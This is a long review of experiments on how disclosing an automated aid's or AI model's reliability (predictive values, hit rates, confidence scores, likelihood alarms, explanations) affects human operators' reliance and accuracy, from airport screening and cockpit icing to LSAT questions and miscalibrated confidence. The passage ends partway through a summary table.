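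Each ten-second round was worth up to 15 points, ten for tracking and five for detection. A wrong decision about the photographs scored nothing, a correct decision not to report scored five, and a correct report scored five minus half a point for each second it took. Every student worked with a less reliable detector for 50 rounds and a more reliable one for another 50. Fifteen rounds in each set of 50 contained a threat.

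The less reliable detector caught 13 of the 15 threats and gave 11 false alarms, while the more reliable one caught 14 and gave 4. One group of students learned each detector's overall success rate, another its predictive values, and a third its hit and correct rejection rates. The experimenters explained the numbers and had students calculate them for a practice example until they got the answer right. The relevant figures then stayed on screen. The table gives results for the less reliable detector first.

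| What the group learned | Figures | Silences left unchecked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.6; 12.2 |
| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% | 84%; 91% | 11.0; 12.2 |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.9; 11.4 |

The scoring rules show why the predictive values were useful. When the less reliable detector sounded, it was wrong 11 times out of 24, so checking the photographs could gain a student about 2.3 points on average, before subtracting the points lost to the delay. When it stayed silent, it was wrong only 2 times out of 26, and checking could gain less than 0.4 points. A student who knew the predictive values, 54% and 92%, could see that checking alarms was a better use of her time, which she could not have worked out from the detector's overall accuracy of 74%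 alone.

The group given predictive values acted in line with them. With the less reliable detector, they left 84% of silences unchecked, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also reported a threat without checking after only 18% of alarms, compared with 32% and 33% in the other groups. The difference in responses to alarms was not statistically significant, but with 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

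Students who learned the hit and correct rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups because they lost points on the joystick task while looking at photographs they did not need to check. Detection accuracy was about the same in every group, at 84–86% with the less reliable detector and 90–91% with the more reliable one. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, so measuring only trust or detection would have missed the effect of which numbers students were given.

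The evidence that predictive values are better to disclose than an overall success rate is weaker. Students given predictive values checked less often when the aid was silent, but their total scores were not significantly higher than those of students given the success rate. The experiment shows that hit rates are worse to disclose than either alternative. It cannot show that any of the three is better than leaving people to learn from experience, because every group was told something about the aid's reliability. These students could also learn from experience, since they saw their results after every round.

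Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. If silence is right 97% of the time, they reason, the operator should check only 3% of silences. In the airport example, they conclude that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But she has no way to know which 16, so she should use the predictive value to help decide whether checking is worthwhile, rather than as a quota. If it is worthwhile, she should check every bag that sets off the alarm, and if it isn't, she should check none. An airport would presumably check them all, because missing a bomb is so much worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

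### Experiments that found no benefit

Two of the null results that Du and colleagues cite test their explanation that hit rates are hard to use. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do three tasks at once, one of which was monitoring gauges that an automated system usually corrected. They told participants that the system's reliability, in effect its hit rate (how often it caught a fault), was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Participants showed no clear gain in trust or performance compared with people in an earlier study who had no such information. This fits the explanation, but a comparison between two separate studies is weak evidence for it.

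The other null result fits less well. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) showed people simulated sonar returns surrounded by rings that indicated how likely a target was to be present. The rings gave a predictive value right where it applied, but people did not get better overall at distinguishing targets from noise. By contrast, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) found that a plain overall success rate helped people who were using four drones to tell enemies from friends. Whether disclosure helps must depend on more than the type of number, perhaps on how much people can see for themselves and whether they have other work to do.

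Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested disclosure on another naval task. Seventy people at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right about 83% of the images in both of its settings, but one setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images, while the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and what false alarm rate to expect.

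The informed group trusted the aid more. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid's threshold was set to give more alarms, even though mines were no more common. The informed group's response bias stayed steady between the settings, which is an improvement, but they did not become significantly better at telling mines from other objects.

The instructions also show how easy it is to misstate these numbers. For the second setting, the script gave the false alarm rate as 24% of trials, but the correct figure was 12%. The 24% applied only to images without a mine, which were half the total. Participants who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced. If specialists can confuse the two denominators, a busy operator reading a manual probably will too.

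The aid did not help much. After some practice, participants working alone judged 84% of the images correctly. With the aid they judged 81% or 82% correctly, depending on the setting, which was no better than the aid by itself. Telling participants about the aid's errors could not make the two together more accurate than either alone, because participants still had to judge from the image whether each box contained a mine, and they were novices at this. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing trained sonar operators, who should recognise errors more quickly, and giving people the predictive value instead.

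### Confidence that changes from case to case

All the figures so far are fixed for a whole session, so an operator can use them to treat alarms differently from silence, but not to judge whether one alarm is more reliable than another. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated confidence display would work better. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft, which makes it closer to current AI than most of the simulated detectors in this field.

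Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tail stall, meaning that they stop producing enough lift. The correct response depends on where the ice is. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but a tail stall requires roughly the opposite. A pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can therefore make the stall worse and has to notice quickly that the response isn't working.

McGuirl and Sarter had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw how confident the system was at each moment. The pilots who saw the system's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

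This experiment is some of the best evidence in the field that reliability information can improve decisions. The participants were experts, the comparison group already had the aid's overall success rate, and the benefit appeared in how the pilots flew, not only in their opinion of the aid. The reversals are especially relevant because low confidence may have prompted the pilots to treat the aid's diagnosis as provisional and keep watching how the aircraft responded. The experiment was small, though, and tested only one aid and one hazard.

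*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports a less encouraging result from 41 students. The students saw each radar image for one second, and then an aid gave its confidence that the image contained a target as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were perfectly calibrated, meaning that targets were present in 25%, 50% and 75% of the respective images. On the clearer images, students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time. Spain and Bliss concluded that people had calibrated their behaviour to the system's confidence.

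The students paid attention to the aid's confidence but did not use it well. Always answering "target" when confidence was 75%, and "no target" when it was 25%, would have been right three times in four. The averages that Spain and Bliss report for the clearer images imply that the students were right only about 70% of the time at both levels. They had the image as well as the aid's advice, so they should have been able to do better than the aid, but they did slightly worse than if they had ignored the images and followed the aid's confidence.

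Spain and Bliss also worry that high confidence from the aid made people report more targets that weren't there. On the clearer images without a target, false reports rose from 36% with no aid to 63% when the aid was 75% confident. Some increase is sensible, because a person who believes a target is likely should need less evidence to report one. But the aid's confidence changed how often students said "target" without making them good enough at picking the right images.

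Irrelevant information about the aid also affected the students. Half read that it was a highly advanced system with superior test scores, and half read that it was obsolete, though its advice and accuracy were the same for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, students told it was advanced reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those told it was obsolete. What operators have heard about a product can therefore affect their decisions even when they see the same confidence level.

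### Alarms with more than one level

A simpler way to convey confidence is a *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels, such as "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a probable one. The detector stays the same, but weak and strong evidence trigger different alerts.

In the airport example, 590 alarms contained 95 real threats. Suppose the scanner could divide them into 190 red alarms with 80 threats and 400 amber alarms with 15. A red alarm would be right 42% of the time and an amber one about 4% of the time. An officer who could open only 190 bags would find 80 threats by choosing the red ones, compared with about 31 if there were only one type of alarm.

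Experiments suggest that people make this distinction. Du and colleagues cite studies, including Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), as showing that people generally trust and depend more on alerts with a higher likelihood. Like Du and colleagues, Wiczorek and Manzey found that much of the benefit appeared in the other task a person was doing. The aid helped people decide when they could safely look away. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, three-level alarms can also make the decisions themselves more accurate.

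With a graded alarm, people may learn to ignore the lower level. In the example, an officer who never opened a bag after an amber alarm would miss 15 threats that a single alarm might have made her check. Whether that is acceptable depends on what she does with the time she saves. The graded version is clearly safer if she would otherwise have stopped responding to alarms altogether, but if she had time to check all 590 bags, the lower level would only give her an excuse to skip some of them.

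### Pilots who want a guarantee

An operator may also refuse to weigh probabilities when they matter. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a system for choosing where to land if a passenger had a heart attack. One mock-up listed nearby airports and flagged problems such as a storm on the route. The other ranked the airports and used colours to show how certain the system was that each would meet the pilot's criteria.

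The pilots wanted a system they could depend on. When the interviewer asked one pilot whether he would worry about missing information or miscalculations, he said that if he had to approach the system that way, "I wouldn't use it at all." Checking it would take more effort than making the decision himself. Storath and colleagues conclude that pilots refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency. But nobody can guarantee that a neural network will be as dependable as these pilots wanted when it faces unfamiliar conditions.

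The pilots' objection is partly about timing. One pilot, who had diverted only four or five times in twelve years, said he would need to use such a system on ordinary flights before he could use it in an abnormal situation. Pilots continually consider where they could land if something went wrong, so a system that flagged problems throughout the flight could give them time to learn its limits and check its sources. They cared more about where the information came from than about how the algorithm combined it, and one suggested linking to the original weather reports and notices.

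McGuirl and Sarter's results suggest that the objection does not apply to every emergency. Their pilots handled a dangerous condition in flight better when they saw updated confidence. But those pilots could see within moments whether the aircraft was responding, whereas a pilot who diverts to the wrong airport may not find out until it is too late to choose another. The interviews also recorded only what three pilots said about mock-ups, and Storath and colleagues present them as work in progress. One of the pilots said that following a certified system could help him defend his decision in court, an incentive that laboratory experiments leave out. That might lead pilots to follow the system even when its displayed confidence is low.

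### From the simulator to the field

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the aid's reliability because they had set it themselves. Du and colleagues note that few studies used a real algorithm. In most, the researchers chose in advance how many hits, misses and false alarms the aid would produce. If these simulated errors were unrelated to what was in the picture, a person could not learn that the aid was bad at one type of case, as real systems often are.

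On a battlefield, nobody knows the predictive value in advance. Suppose a patrol meets 50 enemies and 50 friendly soldiers, 10 of whom have broken transponders. The rifle aid gets no reply from 60 people, and 50 of them (83%) are enemies. The patrol then enters a town and meets 5 enemies, 85 civilians and another 50 friendly soldiers, again with 10 broken transponders. Now the aid gets no reply from 100 people, and only 5% of them are enemies. The device works the same way in both places, but a soldier who still assumed 83% in the town would be dangerously wrong. Bryant similarly notes that when the enemy hides among civilians and changes tactics quickly, soldiers have little time to learn what to look for.

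The participants and tasks also differed from those in the field. Most of the experiments used students, who made the same simple decision dozens of times in an hour and risked at most a small bonus. Wang and colleagues had only about 12 people in each group. Much of the Canadian project ran on a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament*, which gave the researchers precise control, but Bryant acknowledges that it lacked realism.

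Bryant planned to use a field exercise to evaluate the project's account of how soldiers make these decisions, but had to abandon the plan. Military exercises exist to train people, and the organisers were reluctant to change them enough for a controlled comparison. He looked into collecting data at Exercise Bold Quest Plus, held at an air force base in Florida in July 2008. The exercise offered no direct way to measure how well people identified targets, and the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, produced no data because they were helping to run it.

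## Confidence scores compared with explanations in AI-assisted decisions

The experiments with soldiers and pilots do not show whether reliability information helps more than an explanation, because most of the aids they tested gave no explanations. Since about 2020, researchers have compared the two directly. In a typical experiment, online workers or students make judgments with advice from a trained model, and the researchers vary the information shown with the advice.

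### Predicting income

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed participants a few facts from a person's census record, such as age, occupation and education. Participants guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own guess and an AI model's.

The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether participants saw the model's confidence score, whether they saw its prediction before choosing, and whether the model lacked a fact that they had.

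Seeing the model's confidence scores led people to use its prediction more often when its confidence was high and to keep their own guess more often when it was low. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution. In a second experiment, another nine people instead saw a *local explanation*, which shows how much each fact raised or lowered a particular prediction. They did not adjust their reliance case by case in the same way, but nine people are too few to show that local explanations can't have this effect.

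The adjustment did not significantly improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) summarises the accuracy in this task as 65% for people alone, 75% for the model alone and 73% for the two together, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every prediction.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for this is that people and the model found the same cases hard. A record with mixed signals, such as an advanced degree and a part-time job, is difficult for both. When the model's confidence was low, participants rightly trusted it less and relied on their own judgment, but their judgment was also poor in those cases.

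### Shared and separate errors

Two overseers work with the calibrated system from the earlier example, which gives 60 answers at 80% confidence and 40 at 60%. Each overseer would get 70 of the 100 cases right alone. The first struggles with the same cases as the system, and the second with different ones. Both accept the system's answer when its confidence is 80% and use their own when it is 60%.

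| | Right on the 60 high-confidence cases | Right on the 40 low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| First overseer alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Second overseer alone | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| First overseer with the scores | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Second overseer with the scores | 48 | 34 | 82 |

The overseers are equally skilled and respond to the scores in the same way, but only the second gains. If an overseer takes over n cases, the expected number of right answers changes by n × (h − c), where h is her accuracy on those cases and c is the system's. For the first overseer this is 40 × (0.55 − 0.60) = −2, and for the second it is 40 × (0.85 − 0.60) = +10. An overseer needs to know both h and c, but a calibrated confidence score gives her only c.

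The calculation assumes that she takes over every low-confidence case. She could do better by also considering how sure she is of her own answer. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined human and model judgments with a formula that weighted each by its confidence. People were worse than language models at forecasting the results of neuroscience experiments, but adding their judgments to the models' still improved accuracy. The method works when both parties' confidence is well calibrated and they find different questions hard. An overseer who sees only the model's score has to do this weighting in her head.

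*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced trivia players working with AI. In one part of the competition, teams drawn from 23 players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. The teams did better with AI than either people or AI did alone. When neither the team nor its AI teammates were right at first, the team still reached the right answer 5.5% of the time, which it could not have done by choosing among the answers already given.

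The scores probably helped little. When players and AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's reported confidence was hardly better than chance. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players always saw scores and explanations together, so the matches do not isolate the effect of either.

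### Explanations on top of confidence

Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help about 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise bad advice.

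Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of them. In the third, they answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, that tested logic, and the AI was right on 65%. Each condition had about 100 participants. They were told after every question whether they had been right, and they could earn bonuses for high accuracy.

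Every group that had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighting on the words or sentences that supported an answer for reviews, and a short written argument for LSAT questions.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence they reached 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, every assisted group also beat both people alone and the AI alone, and adding explanations again made no significant difference.

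This overall result combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

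The book reviews also show that an AI helps people less when its errors overlap with theirs. The AI was right on many of the beer reviews and LSAT questions that unaided people often got wrong, but this happened less often on the book reviews. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy above their unaided level by only 2.2% in relative terms on the book reviews, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT. Among the participants whose written comments the researchers analysed, 30% of those judging book reviews mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

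For the reviews, the confidence scores were good at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers split each set of 50 at the median confidence, the AI got 24 of the 25 answers right in the upper half and 18 of the 25 in the lower half. The lower half, which an overseer would check first, therefore contained seven of the eight errors. But the AI was still right on 72% of that half, so an overseer who took over those reviews would improve on the AI only by getting more than 72% of them right.

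Bansal and colleagues also tried to use the confidence scores to improve the explanations. The AI's explanation supported only its own answer when confidence was high, but also supported the alternative when confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice but did not significantly raise their accuracy. A person can know that the AI may be wrong without knowing the right answer, especially on the LSAT, where each question has four options.

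On the beer reviews, participants who saw this adaptive format with explanations written by one of the researchers were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. But more of them rated the AI's help as useful, 70% compared with 57%.

The experiment does not show how much the confidence scores themselves helped, because no group saw the AI's answer without one. In the written comments, 22% of participants mentioned using the scores. Some had a cut-off, such as the one who wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." (Marvin was the AI's name.)

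### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, included groups that saw only the AI's answer. They tested science and engineering students on Raven-style puzzles, in which a person works out the missing picture in a pattern, and later on LSAT questions.

In a first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, rated out of five, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

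The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students. One group had no help, and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer plus either a written explanation, a heatmap of influential parts of the picture, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. Everyone did ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six. Students without help got 24.6% right, while the assisted groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

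Cohen and colleagues also measured *error recovery*, how often students gave the right answer when the AI's was wrong. The rate was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Each group had 20 students and four wrong AI answers, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80 opportunities. The test across all four assisted groups gave p = 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Students who saw probabilities also followed right answers less often (75.8% against 84.2%), but this difference was not significant either.

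Even a clearer difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups used different AIs. One group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model. The other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The students may have faced different kinds of error as a result. DCNet's probabilities for every option also showed which answer it ranked second. Students who doubted its first choice could try the second, so some of the recoveries may have come from this hint rather than from better-placed trust.

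The order reversed on the LSAT questions. Eighty students worked in four groups with answers from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six out of ten questions.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
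| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Students who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

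One likely reason is that the scores did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an LSAT question and its explanation are both arguments in words, so a reader can check one against the other. A reader checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle first has to translate it back into shapes and positions.

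This does not explain why the expert explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did less well. Bansal and colleagues had written an argument for each wrong option in the same style as the arguments for right ones. An AI's explanation of its own mistaken answer may contain a visible gap that a careful writer would have covered up, though neither experiment tested this. The results do count against any general rule that confidence scores work better than explanations, because an explanation that people can check can help them find the right answer, and a probability may not.

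### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each paper reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the team's advantage as Hedges' g, the difference between averages divided by the typical spread among participants. If people's accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of two points.

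On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to the size of this shortfall.

| What people saw | Number of results | Team compared with the better party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
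| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

The loss was smaller where people saw confidence scores, but the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. The experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs, so the 101 results with confidence scores do not show what would have happened in the same experiments without them.

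Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the team usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That would fit the income experiment, where the model was ten points more accurate than the participants and they could add little to its accuracy.

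They also suggest that researchers should put less emphasis on confidence scores and explanations, but their averages are a weak reason to do so. Results varied greatly between experiments, and one would expect an average near zero if explanations help on some tasks and hurt on others, as Cohen and colleagues' results suggest they might. The averages do give designers a reason not to add a score or an explanation to every system and expect the human and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone.

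*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, found the same overall pattern for generative AI. Across the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, teams again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. They may have helped people judge the AI's advice, or may only have persuaded people to accept more advice from an AI that usually outperformed them. The analysis reports no result for confidence scores.

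### Learning from outcomes

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out which of its answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis gave participants this feedback during the main task. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

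When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the team tended to do better (g = 0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues calculate that the data from experiments with explanations were about 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it did not.

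This is an association between experiments, since none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, an earlier version of the paper, includes Bansal and colleagues' experiments among those with feedback. In their experiments, the groups that saw explanations did better than either people or the AI working alone, but so did the groups that saw only confidence scores. Part of the apparent benefit of combining explanations with feedback therefore comes from experiments in which explanations added nothing.

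The finding is about explanations, so any conclusion about confidence scores is an inference. Berger and colleagues found that the overall effect of feedback had the same direction when they accounted for whether people saw confidence scores, but they did not estimate the effect of feedback on people who saw them. In experiments without explanations, some of which showed scores, the evidence leaned slightly against feedback making any difference.

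There is still reason to expect feedback to help people use confidence scores, because an overseer needs to learn how often this particular system is right when its score is 90%, and how her own accuracy compares on the cases where the score is low. Learning this takes many cases. Suppose that ten of the 30 answers in a typical experiment have a score of 90%. If the score is accurate, there is a 26% chance that two or more of the ten will be wrong. If such answers are right only 70% of the time, there is a 15% chance of seeing at most one error. A fair test of whether people can learn to use confidence scores would need far more than 30 cases, or would have to show people how often earlier answers with the same score had been right.

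## What people do when the displayed confidence is wrong

An overseer who sees a confidence score of 80% usually cannot tell whether answers with that score are right 80% of the time. To study how people respond when the scores are wrong, researchers have changed the scores while keeping the AI's answers the same.

In one pair of online experiments, people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help they were right about 65% of the time. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

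Participants in the first experiment rarely noticed when the confidence scores were wrong. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little evidence for judging the scores. Those with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong answers, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both groups gained less accuracy from the AI than the group with accurate scores did.

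In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Most now recognised the fault. Compared with people in the first experiment, those with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so their decisions were no better. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 12.5 points with the well-calibrated AI, 8.0 with the overconfident one and 7.0 with the underconfident one.

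Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were no worse. A participant who knew the size of the error could have subtracted ten points from each score. An answer at 80% would then count as 70%, which was still better than most people's own guess. The wording of the warning may have contributed to the loss of trust, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one.

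### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that ten of the 20 were right. In an earlier pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

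On eight puzzles the label matched the suggestion, meaning that a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence. Accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the suggestion. On seven puzzles the label pointed the wrong way, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. (The other five had medium confidence.)

Showing low confidence in a right suggestion and showing high confidence in a wrong one both did harm. Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds that people ended up wrong with the odds that they ended up right, so a ratio above 1 means that most ended up wrong. Among people who started with a wrong answer and then saw a right suggestion, the ratio was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low. Among people who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, the ratio was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with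 low. Most of this second group kept their right answer even when the AI was highly confident, so low confidence led people to reject good advice more easily than high confidence led them to accept bad advice.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors, and each of those would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. Their result instead shows the effect of discrimination, with how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how little they gain when it does the reverse. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the gap.

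### A burst of confident errors

A system can also be reliable for a while, fail, and recover. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and immediately learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

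Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. A participant who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence in rounds 11 to 15, then returned to normal.

These participants were still betting less at the end of the game, averaging 5.3 cents over the last 20 rounds, compared with 6.8 cents in a group that never saw the burst. Their judgment had almost recovered by then, as they were right about 90% of the answers, against 92% in the other group. But because they bet less, they earned 158 cents from round 19 onwards, compared with 207 for the group without a burst. People who saw nine confident errors earned 118. A single confident error did not reduce bets significantly.

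Five right answers given with very low confidence lowered bets less than confident errors did, though they also cut earnings. In another version of the game, the AI made confident errors on only trivia or only mathematics questions. People then bet less on both types, but the drop was larger for the type with the errors. They partly distinguished the AI's strengths from its weaknesses without being told what these were.

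Dhuliawala and colleagues use bet size to measure trust in the AI. The measure is imperfect because participants could also bet ten cents that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows that someone is unsure how to judge the AI. That uncertainty was reasonable here, since only the experimenters knew that the fault was over. A radiologist whose program had just made five confident mistakes would be right to stay cautious for more than 45 cases.

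### Learning to read a faulty score

People can do much better when the displayed confidence is always wrong in the same way. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out what the confidence scores meant.

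The AI was right half the time in every group. In the standard group, a confidence score above 50% usually meant the answer was right. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. A fourth group saw reversed scores, which were high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

Between the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% in the standard group, from 55% to 87% with overconfident scores, and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones. With reversed scores it rose from 42% to 69%.

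Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities, *baseline trust* (b) and *confidence sensitivity* (w). If c is the AI's confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the probability that the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 treats every score as the actual chance of being right. Raising b increases trust at every score, while raising w makes the person respond more strongly to differences between scores. A person with a negative w trusts low scores more than high ones. On average, participants started with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7, so they treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and a score of 90% as about 89%.

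After each round, the person subtracts her estimate from the result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She adds a fraction of this difference to b, and a fraction of the difference multiplied by log(c / (1 − c)) to w. Suppose both fractions are 0.2 and the AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The difference is −0.89, so b falls to about 0.42 and w to about 0.31. The next time she sees 90%, she treats it as 75% instead of 89%. She also treats 50% as 60% instead of 65%, so the error lowers her trust at both confidence levels, but more at 90%.

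By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to almost 3. These participants treated a confidence score of 50% as about a 13% chance of being right but still trusted scores of 90%.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Their sensitivity to the scores had dropped to about zero, so they had stopped using them but had not worked out that they should read them backwards.

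### Feedback and steady faults

The experiments differ in what participants could find out and in what there was to learn.

| Experiment | Fault in the scores | Feedback on correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City photographs, no warning | Ten points too high or too low on average | None | People rarely noticed and decided worse |
| City photographs, with warning | The same | Ten practice photographs only | People noticed but rejected too many right answers |
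| Fregosi and colleagues | Label pointed the wrong way on 7 of 20 puzzles | None described | Almost no gain on those puzzles |
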